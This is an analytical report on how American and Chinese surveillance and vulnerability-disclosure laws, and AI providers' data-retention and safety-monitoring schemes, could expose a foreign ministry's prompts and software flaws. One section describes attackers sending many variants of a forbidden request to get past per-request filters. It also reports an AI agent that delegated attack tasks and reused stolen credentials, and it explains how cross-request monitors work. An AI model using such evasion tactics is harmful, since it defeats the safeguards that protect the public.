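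That gives supporters of the old law a reason to act before the new members arrive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants renewal this year and has warned of "a very different 702" if Congress waits. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Demand Progress and 26 other groups oppose using the defence bill to renew the law, in a letter announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026).

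The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on a joint text and had not decided whether it would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open on 4 December.

The main dispute matters little to a foreign ministry. Reformers want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications, but agencies could still search for a French or Indian official's messages without one. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could matter to foreign customers of AI companies, depending on the final wording.

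### Individual orders against a foreign government

If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally have to use the older part of FISA after March and ask the secret court for a separate order for each target. The court hears only from the government, which must show probable cause that the target is a "foreign power" or its agent, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the account or place to be monitored. The government must also describe the information it wants, say how long the surveillance will last and propose rules for handling Americans' data.

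This test is demanding when the target is a private person but almost automatic when it is a ministry, because FISA's definition of a foreign power begins with "a foreign government or any component thereof". The US government needs no evidence of spying, terrorism or any other crime. It has to show that the account belongs to the ministry, which the provider's billing records might well prove. A senior official must also certify that ordinary investigation could not reasonably produce the same information. An order against a foreign government can last up to a year, while the invented ministry needs three months to repair its flaws. FISA allows searches as well as surveillance, so the agencies can get both old transcripts and new ones.

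The end of Section 702 would matter more for private companies. Infosys runs India's service-tax system, but that does not make it part of the Indian government. To get an individual order against Infosys, an agency would have to show that the Indian government directs and controls it or that it is acting as India's agent. Section 702 required only that Infosys be foreign, abroad and likely to have foreign intelligence. An agency would also find it easier to get an individual order against a state-owned bank than against a private one such as BBVA.

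Agencies would also have to drop most of their targets. If each of the 349,823 people and organisations targeted in 2025 had needed a separate application, the court would have received about 960 a day. But agencies would be unlikely to drop a foreign defence ministry that was sending its source code to an American company.

FISA also lets the President, through the Attorney General, authorise surveillance without a court order for up to a year. The surveillance must be directed solely at communications that travel by means used "exclusively" by foreign powers, and it must be unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. A shared AI service fails the first condition because everyone's prompts pass through the same system. A separate installation that a provider ran for one foreign government would come closer to meeting it, even though that government may have paid extra for the separation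 to improve its security.

### Collection outside the United States

When American agencies collect intelligence abroad without compelling a company to help, they mostly work under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. No court approves targets who are foreigners outside the United States. The agency needs an authorised foreign-intelligence purpose, and an order President Biden signed in 2022 lists understanding the capabilities of foreign governments and militaries as one such purpose. Learning about a foreign army's unpatched flaws fits that purpose fairly easily.

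Order 12333 does not let US agencies force Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over anything, but it does permit them to intercept traffic, break into foreign systems and recruit insiders. In the best-known example, documents leaked by Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. Both companies were already subject to Section 702 directives, so the interception gave the agencies a second way to obtain their data.

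Encryption now protects much of that traffic, so an agency that taps the line between a ministry and an AI provider would have to break into the machines at one end to read the data. But a ministry that insists on European hosting is moving its data to where American agencies face fewer legal restraints. If its provider is American, the data also remains open to a warrant or a FISA order. Whether European hosting is safer on balance depends on how hard the servers are to break into.

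Agencies may use this route more if Section 702 is not renewed. On 6 June, days before the law expired, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could expand collection abroad, but it would conflict with FISA if it covered collection from companies inside the United States, because Congress made FISA the exclusive legal basis for most electronic surveillance there.

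Companies can also give information to the government willingly, as some do through Project Glasswing, and none of these powers is needed then.

### What the companies' figures can show

CMS thinks European worries about the CLOUD Act are overblown, and it cites figures to support this. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests from law-enforcement agencies around the world for its business cloud customers' data. It gave American agencies content belonging to five non-American business customers who stored their data outside the United States. None of the five was in the EU or one of its close trading partners. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has never given the US government content that a business or government cloud customer stored outside the United States.

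These numbers are good evidence about criminal warrants. They fit what the law would suggest, since prosecutors seldom need a foreign company's files and must justify the request to a judge when they do. The numbers are weaker evidence about customers whose data is not stored outside the United States. If OpenAI processed an Indian customer's prompt in the United States, a count of data stored overseas would not include a copy made there.

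An intelligence agency would seek data under FISA rather than with a criminal warrant. The FISA court's orders are classified, and a foreign ministry has no right to learn that it was a target. Microsoft's count of 173 requests covers law enforcement, so it could be the same even if American agencies were regularly reading foreign ministries' prompts under FISA. CMS's paper is about the CLOUD Act, and its reassurance does not carry over to FISA.

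There is no publicly known case of an American agency using FISA to get a foreign government's code or list of flaws from an AI company. The public record could look the same whether or not this has happened. Agencies have the legal powers to do it, and the number of Section 702 targets shows that they have used one of those powers on a huge scale. How often they have used them on AI providers is unknown, so a ministry deciding what to send has to plan for what agencies can legally demand rather than rely on the public record.

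Federal law limits what AI companies can publish about government requests, so even better reporting could not show exactly how often US agencies demand foreign customers' data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release counts of government requests, but a company that has received FISA orders may report them only as a range, and the lowest range starts at zero. "0–499" could mean one order or several hundred. A single order can also cover many accounts, and the company cannot say which countries those accounts belong to.

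The delay is even longer for new products. In the more detailed report formats, a company must wait 540 days before it counts the first FISA order it receives for a new service. If an AI company received such an order for a new code scanner in early December 2026, the order could not appear in those figures until late May 2028, more than a year after the invented ministry would have repaired its last flaw.

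## Chinese law: the duty to report software flaws to the state

American agencies have to ask an AI company for its customers' data. Chinese agencies can ask too, but China also requires some companies to report software flaws without being asked. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had to tell the industry ministry within two days, often before it has a fix. The report can then reach the Ministry of State Security (MSS), an intelligence service that hacks foreign targets.

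The duty to report software flaws comes from China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV). *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes it as covering all discovered flaws. The regulations' wording is narrower, which matters if a Chinese AI model finds a flaw in a foreign ministry's code.

### Who has to report

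The regulations give different duties to different groups, which Duan and Xie (2021) set out in a table in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Only "network product providers", the companies that supply hardware or software, have the two-day deadline. It applies when a company discovers or learns of a flaw "in a network product provided by it", as Mok (2021) translates the rule in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The company must check the flaw, fix it and warn users. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the company's report to the ministry has to give the product's name, model and version, the technical characteristics of the flaw, and the harm the flaw could do.

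Companies that run networks must fix flaws in their own systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty to report them. The regulations only "encourage" everyone else to report flaws, and let them choose among four state databases, one of which belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). A 2019 draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), also only encouraged outsiders to report.

People who look for flaws may not publish one before the maker has a fix, though the industry and police ministries may do so after assessing it. They also may not release attack tools. One clause, quoted in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, bans giving details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers". A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about an undisclosed flaw in Windows, but not a German bank that uses Windows.

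A product provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000) if it refuses to correct the breach or the breach causes harm. Researchers face smaller fines, but the authorities can also close their websites and revoke their business licences. These penalties are based on the Cybersecurity Law, and amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine. A company that fails to report a flaw in its product can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions (CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

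### How reports reach the Ministry of State Security

The RMSV does not mention sending the two-day reports to the MSS. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, explains how they could still get there. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database called the CNVD and gives a list of partner organisations access to its reports.

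That list includes the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches how to carry out and defend against long-running intrusions.

The MSS also collects flaws directly, through a database called the CNNVD. The regulations send the two-day reports to the industry ministry, although *China* (2024), by the French security company Intrinsec, treats the CNNVD as their destination. The CNNVD relies on companies that sign up as "technical support units". A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Intrinsec says that submissions to the national database include proof-of-concept code.

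The number of these companies rose from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that together they must employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Some of the companies also take part in the mandatory system. Of 103 companies on the membership lists of the industry ministry's databases, 48 also contribute to the CNNVD.

### Do the reports feed hacking?

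Cary and Del Rosso show that the MSS has access to reported flaws, but they have less evidence of what it does with them. They worked from Chinese regulations, membership lists, procurement documents and the CNNVD's handbook. The figure of 1,955 flaws is the sum of the companies' quotas, and outsiders cannot count how many the companies actually deliver. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to the industry ministry's platform, and only between 8 am and 8 pm, so the researchers could not see who reads the reports.

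They conclude that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives for use in attacks. The inference is reasonable because the agency runs hacking operations, but they did not trace any particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack.

Some of the best evidence is older than the RMSV. In 2017, Recorded Future's analysts compared publication dates and found signs that the MSS had held back serious flaws from its public database while its hackers used them. The MSS later altered some of the dates. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission of the US Congress, stated as fact that the MSS "exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government".

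Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, provide similar evidence. Its employees discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system". The chats show that i-Soon expected the state to have new flaws to share, but they do not show that i-Soon received any, and they concern a contest rather than the two-day reports.

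The number of zero-days used by Chinese groups since 2021 can't settle whether the regulations contribute to hacking, because both a rise and a fall can be read as evidence that they do. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the regulations' first year and called the RMSV a "likely" cause. Recorded Future then counted a fall from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024, followed by ten out of 104 worldwide for part of 2025. It thinks China may be stockpiling flaws for a crisis, but concedes that investigators may be missing some attacks.

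The drop in public disclosures is stronger evidence. The CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Chinese researchers presumably kept finding them. One foreign company that was reporting its own flaws to Beijing told Cary and Del Rosso that it was receiving far fewer reports of flaws from China, and that the ministry passed on none of the flaws others had found in its products. Still, the CNVD may have published less because it was waiting for fixes, and the drop doesn't show that the withheld flaws were given to hackers.

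### Does the duty cover a flaw in a customer's code?

Suppose the hypothetical ministry with 40 flaws in its code had sent that code to a model running in China. Under the wording given by Mok and by Duan and Xie, the AI company would probably not have to report the flaws, because it supplied the model and not the software that contains them. It would have to report a flaw in its own chat app.

Other specialists read the duty more broadly. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) also applies the two-day deadline to network operators, which include AI companies that serve customers online. Cary and Del Rosso say companies must report flaws in products they use, and suggest that researchers may have to report flaws in other companies' code.

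They base that suggestion on what happened to Alibaba. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The industry ministry heard about the flaw from others two weeks later. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months for failing to report promptly. Alibaba did not make Log4j but used it in its own products, so the case also fits the narrow reading. The punishment was also a loss of standing with the ministry rather than one of the fines in the regulations.

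The narrow reading is legally more convincing, because there would be no reason to "encourage" outsiders to report if every finder had to. But the Alibaba case gives a Chinese company good reason to report when in doubt, even if its lawyers favor the narrow reading.

If the broad reading is right, the industry ministry would receive all 40 flaws by day two, before the invented ministry had fixed any. Anyone the industry ministry shared them with would get about 1,765 flaw-days, compared with about 1,460 from a theft on day 10. Commercial software gets fixed faster. Cary and Del Rosso cite data from 2018–2019 in which companies took nine days on average to patch a reported flaw, so a two-day deadline would give the state about a week before the patch.

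The rules predate commercial code scanning by chatbot and have several gaps. It is unclear whether a company "discovers" a flaw when its model describes one in an answer that no employee reads, or whether a program that a ministry wrote for itself and never sold counts as a "network product".

Suppose the model finds an undisclosed flaw in a commercial firewall that the ministry uses. If the AI company counts as an organisation that looks for flaws, the clause on foreigners could make it illegal to send the ministry that answer, because the ministry is an overseas organisation and did not make the firewall. Yet the same regulations would encourage the company to tell the MSS. It is unclear whether a regulator would ever apply the clause to an automated answer.

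The duty can also apply when no Chinese model is involved. A European company that sells industrial controllers in China is a product provider there. If it scans its controllers with Claude in Paris and finds a flaw, it may have to report it to the Chinese ministry within two days. In that case, choosing an American AI provider would not keep the flaw from the ministry, and the provider would know about it too.

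Security companies that sell AI scanning may be a bigger worry than general AI companies. Recorded Future names Qihoo 360, Qi An Xin, Huawei and NSFocus among the firms that pass software flaws to the state. A technical support unit that scanned a foreign customer's code could use any new flaws it found to meet its yearly quota. No public evidence shows that any company has done this.

### Laws that let agencies ask for the rest

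Even if the AI company has no duty to report the 40 flaws, Chinese agencies can ask for them. Three laws matter here.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. An intelligence officer could use the law to ask an AI company for a ministry's prompts, and the company could not tell the ministry. If the company stores readable prompts, it can hand them over without building a back door. The prompts could therefore be exposed even if Huawei's lawyers were right when they told an American regulator in 2018 that Chinese law does not let agencies order a company to plant a back door in its equipment.

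The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need their data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but these do not require a judge's approval. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's permission, much as American law bars providers from giving prompts to most foreign governments.

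Article 30 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies. For an AI company, that could plausibly mean searching its logs for one customer's scans. Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, twice as long as the invented ministry needs to repair its flaws, though the logs need not contain full prompts.

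Under Article 32, departments that obtain information while protecting cybersecurity may use it only for "safeguarding cybersecurity". But an official could argue that watching a hostile army's networks safeguards China's own, and the limit may not apply at all to an agency that obtained the data for intelligence purposes.

### Where the prompts go, and who has barred the services

All these powers are easier to use when the data is in China. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company abroad, says in its privacy policy that it stores users' inputs on servers there. Alibaba also offers its Qwen models from data centres in Singapore, though the parent company remains subject to Chinese law.

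Several governments acted against DeepSeek in 2025. Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator halted new downloads and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app because it illegally transferred users' data to China.

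Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government use on security grounds, with Australia citing an "unacceptable level of security risk". The Czech government banned it from public administration because DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, has to cooperate with the Chinese state.

DeepSeek can address the privacy complaints by changing its practices, as it did in South Korea, where people could download the app again within about ten weeks. It cannot answer the Czech objection while it remains a Chinese company. That objection would still apply if DeepSeek used a data centre in Singapore, but not if customers ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

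India's finance ministry took a different approach in January 2025, telling staff not to use AI tools, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. Of these responses, this is the closest to the problem of leaked flaws because the ministry saw the danger in sending data to any outside provider.

### Beijing has the same worry

Chinese officials worry about foreign products for much the same reasons. Under the Cybersecurity Law, an operator of critical infrastructure must get a security review before it buys a product that could affect national security. If it uses a product that failed the review or was never reviewed, it can be fined up to ten times the purchase price. The MSS and 12 other government bodies issued the review rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全审查办法* (2021) (Cybersecurity Review Measures). In 2023, after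 one such review, regulators told critical infrastructure operators to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron.

Reviewers also get a close look at the product, and an MSS office can take part in the reviews. Security Affairs reported in 2017 that Recorded Future had warned that the office could use them to find flaws in foreign technology. A foreign company that wants to sell to a Chinese power grid may therefore have to reveal its product's weaknesses to an intelligence service, with no AI model involved.

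In January 2026, Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms because they feared it could send confidential information abroad. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He was concerned that such models find flaws very fast, which would be a danger even if no Chinese company ever sent them a prompt. He did not accuse either model of having been used against China.

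Chinese law also makes it risky to send details of software flaws to an American model. Operators of critical infrastructure need a security assessment before they send important data abroad. On a literal reading of the RMSV, a Chinese researcher who pastes an undisclosed flaw into Claude has given it to an overseas organisation.

### A standing duty and case-by-case powers

The United States has no equivalent of the two-day rule. Companies and researchers report flaws voluntarily, and Cary and Del Rosso note that nobody can compel them to submit flaws to the public catalogue. American agencies also want zero-days. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses a later Atlantic Council report, which argued that the US needs a stronger supply of working attacks to stay competitive. But an agency that wants a particular company's flaws has to buy, find or steal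 them, or use a legal power against whoever holds them.

This difference is big for software sold in China, because the Chinese state receives reports of flaws it did not know to ask for, from companies that may have no connection with any intelligence target. It is much smaller for the invented ministry's private code. If the narrow reading of the RMSV is right, both states would have to ask the AI company, and both could do so in secret. An American company could at least challenge the demand in a court that has some independence from the agency, but Chinese companies have no comparable court.

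Practice in China is also less uniform than the regulations. Cary and Del Rosso found signs of friction between the agencies over the industry ministry's compulsory database, which undercut the older voluntary ones. The ministry's list of companies reporting flaws in their own industrial products included only a handful of foreign firms.

Some flaws that Chinese models help find become public. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report released on 30 November 2026 by researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities. They found 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, and credited Chinese models with helping to find them. The report's release shows that China does not keep every serious flaw secret, though a Chinese agency could still have seen these flaws first.

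Patchy enforcement should reassure a small software company more than a foreign defence ministry, because officials who never follow up on a missing report about a shopping app could still ask for a list of flaws in another country's military systems.

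## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the alternatives to it

A government that demands a customer's old prompts can get only what the provider has kept. Some large customers had therefore negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and began keeping all their inputs and outputs for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the new rule overrode existing ZDR agreements.

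Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, three versions of Mythos and three of Fable. Older Claude models kept their ZDR terms, so the rule did not affect Infosys and TCS while they were patching with Opus 4.7. Customers turn retention on for a whole workspace (a division of their account), so a ministry that wants ZDR for its other work has to do that work in a separate workspace.

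### Why Anthropic wanted the logs

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Its example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A filter that checks each request separately cannot connect them. In September the company described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

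The logs can also protect the customer. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from its business customers, which it said was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A ministry would presumably want to know if someone used its stolen login to plan attacks.

OpenAI agrees that patterns across requests matter. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). But a ministry's own security team would ask the same questions.

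The two exceptions to the 30-day limit are flagged data and data that Anthropic is legally required to keep. The limits on human review described earlier apply to these logs, and eligible customers can use their own encryption keys.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic said its 30-day retention rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI announced a different approach the following week.

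### Where the 30-day copy sits

The rule applies wherever a customer buys the model, but the company that holds the retained copy varies. Anthropic holds it when the customer buys directly from Anthropic or through Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic processes the data.

Amazon sells Claude in two ways. Anthropic holds the retained data under "Claude Platform on AWS", but the data stays with Amazon under Amazon Bedrock. A procurement officer who knows only that the ministry "uses Claude on Amazon" can't tell which company would receive a legal demand for the data.

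AWS told Bedrock customers in June, before it stopped sharing their data with Anthropic, that Anthropic also required human review. Securosis' *aws destroyed the value proposition for bedrock* quotes Amazon's warning at the time that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", and complains that Amazon had gone from a neutral broker to a "passthrough".

Bedrock still keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, so the same ministry would leave a much smaller record by using one of those models on Bedrock instead. If a customer has set its account to ZDR and someone calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request rather than storing it.

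It is less clear whether retained data leaves Google's cloud. Anthropic says it stays there, but Google Cloud says customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let it share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's systems read the data where it is stored. Alternatively, Google's page may still describe the June arrangement. A ministry should get the answer in writing before it sends any code.

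### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). It is meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the outline, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of the technical guide, adds details about storage. For a customer with ZDR, it works like this:

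1. The customer sends a prompt and the model answers. Automated classifiers check the exchange, as they already did under ordinary ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer. It then writes them to the customer's own storage account at Amazon or Microsoft.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy of it.
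4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal against a suspension.

If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record. But the automated systems have to read exchanges to compare them, so they must be able to use the customer's key while they work. The arrangement is private only if OpenAI's staff cannot use the same access. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses protected hardware as one way to prevent this. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Updates are a worry because whoever can change the monitoring software might be able to change what it reports.

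A ministry that signs up for this version of ZDR therefore has a month-long archive in its own cloud account. It contains a sample of the ministry's traffic and the exchanges that a classifier flagged as most suspicious. For a security team, those are probably the exchanges about exploiting flaws. OpenAI no longer holds a readable copy that an agency could demand, but a thief who got into the ministry's account and obtained the keys would find the most dangerous material already selected.

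OpenAI started introducing PSP in phases on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper that month and now cites an appendix to the paper in its documentation.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. The company designed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, so work must have started well before OpenAI's preview.

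EFS also moves stored prompts and outputs into the customer's own cloud account, where the customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then search a "rolling window" of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window.

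When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API. Pogorelec reports that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems.

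EFS appears to store more than PSP, which writes a record only when a classifier refers an exchange or the sampling policy selects it. The two systems also differ in who receives their alerts. OpenAI learns the type and severity of each alert, while Anthropic sends its flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether its own staff learn that a case exists. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ordinary ZDR agreements, so it may well keep something similar here.

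Customers can separately opt into storing the data themselves, using their own keys, or having only automated review under EFS. So a ministry could truthfully say it uses EFS even if Anthropic still holds its data. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers who store their own data pay the cloud company for storage.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had reached public beta by 24 November. It works with Claude bought directly or through Amazon or Google, but not yet through Microsoft. Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can change or withdraw that offer.

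The ZDR offer names only the Fable versions, and 30 days remains the default for all six models. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrongly implies that the June rule has ended. CERT-In and ENISA were given access to Mythos, so they may still be leaving a 30-day record unless they have negotiated private terms.

Anthropic has also published less about the engineering. In July, before it announced EFS, Anthropic referred customers to a technical white paper on its security programme, but the current version of the page no longer mentions the paper. Anthropic did not promise a paper on EFS in its September announcement.

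### What each company offers now

OpenAI's ZDR is also less absolute than the comparison with Anthropic suggested. Under its documentation, OpenAI can make a particular model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after giving written notice. It then keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reads it "unless required by applicable law". If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI can therefore do to one customer roughly what Anthropic did to all of its customers in June.

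The importance of the exception for legal requirements depends on who holds the keys to these logs. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to any content it stored for PSP, and that its staff would have no copy. If that applies to these logs, a legal demand for human review would achieve little without the customer's help. If OpenAI can decrypt them, they are much like ordinary logs from an agency's point of view. A customer whose model loses ZDR should ask OpenAI whether it can decrypt the logs.

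ZDR also covers only some of a provider's products. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and the stored data of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic excludes beta products from ZDR unless it agrees otherwise. Security teams increasingly rely on agents, so a provider might immediately delete the prompts about a single file but keep the transcript of a week-long search for flaws.

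To get zero data retention with Google's own models, customers have to change settings and avoid certain features, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. For instance, Google's Deep Research agent stores prompts and search results for seven days. Customers cannot turn this off, but they can delete a session earlier. Mistral, the obvious European alternative, also kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default under its 2025 terms.

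| Provider and models | Usual retention | How a business gets ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | At least 30 days | No public offer |
| Anthropic: Fable | At least 30 days | Temporary offer to eligible customers, until EFS |
| Anthropic: older Claude models | Usually 30 days | By agreement |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | By approval, which OpenAI can withdraw for particular models |
| Google: its own models | Depends on the feature | By changing settings and avoiding some features |
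| Mistral (2025 terms) | 30 days | On request, at Mistral's discretion |

A ministry that buys from Mistral on ordinary terms may have its data stored longer than one that buys from OpenAI with zero data retention (ZDR), so choosing a European company does not by itself shorten retention. It does change which government would have the easiest legal route to the data.

### What deletion protects against

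A backward-looking demand covers data the provider already holds, so the amount exposed is roughly the daily traffic multiplied by the number of days the provider keeps it. If the invented ministry sends 5,000 prompts a day, a demand would expose about 150,000 prompts under 30-day retention, 35,000 under seven-day retention, and almost none under ZDR.

Flagged material can add a lot to the total, because Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. If its systems flag 2% of the ministry's prompts, or 100 a day, then after two years Anthropic could hold 73,000 flagged prompts as well as 147,000 ordinary ones from the past month. That total of 220,000 is almost 50% more than if nothing were flagged, and the extra prompts would mostly be the ones that looked like attacks.

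For a single large scan, the timing matters more than the volume. Suppose the scan that found the ministry's 40 flaws took one day, and the results exist only in the provider's 30-day log. An agency that demanded the results on a random day in the following year would have about an 8% chance of getting them. But the provider holds them during the month when they are most useful, and 27 of the flaws are still open when it deletes the log on day 30.

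Under the Stored Communications Act, an American agency can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and extend that for another 90, while it seeks a court order. It does not need a judge's approval to do this. If the request arrives on day 29, the provider must keep the log well past the 30-day limit, though the agency still needs separate legal authority to read it.

A forward-looking demand tells the provider to copy what arrives from now on, as a FISA order can. Deletion does not help here, because the provider has to have each prompt in readable form to answer it. Storing the records in the customer's own account does not help either, since each prompt passes through the provider's machines first. (When the customer uses Bedrock, those machines are Amazon's.)

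ZDR can still limit what a forward-looking demand collects, depending on how the ministry uses the model. Suppose the agency serves its order on day 20, when 32 flaws remain open. The provider has kept nothing from the original scan, so the agency has to wait for new prompts. If the engineers ask the model about each flaw only when they start repairing it, the agency learns of each one about two days before it is fixed, which adds up to about 70 flaw-days over the remaining repairs. But if the ministry rescans the whole code base on day 45 to check its progress, the agency gets all 20 flaws still open, or about 470 flaw-days. A 30-day log would have given it the original list on day 20, for about 1,120 flaw-days.

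An agency could also demand past records from the customer's archive under PSP or EFS. Amazon, Google or Microsoft usually stores that archive, so the agency could ask that company for the encrypted files, but they would be useless without the key. The ministry therefore gains most from customer-held storage when the company that stores the files doesn't also control the key.

### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

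An American court can override an AI provider's promise to delete data. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that users might be deleting chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

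The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface without ZDR. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or customers with ZDR. A district judge rejected OpenAI's objection in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days, but it had to keep the material it had already preserved.

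If a foreign official had pasted a list of software flaws into an ordinary ChatGPT account on 14 May and then deleted the chat, OpenAI's servers would still have held a copy that autumn because of a publishers' lawsuit over newspaper articles. No intelligence agency was involved, and the publishers had no interest in software flaws. OpenAI had to preserve the logs but did not have to hand them all over. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Removing names from a conversation may leave a description of a flaw intact.

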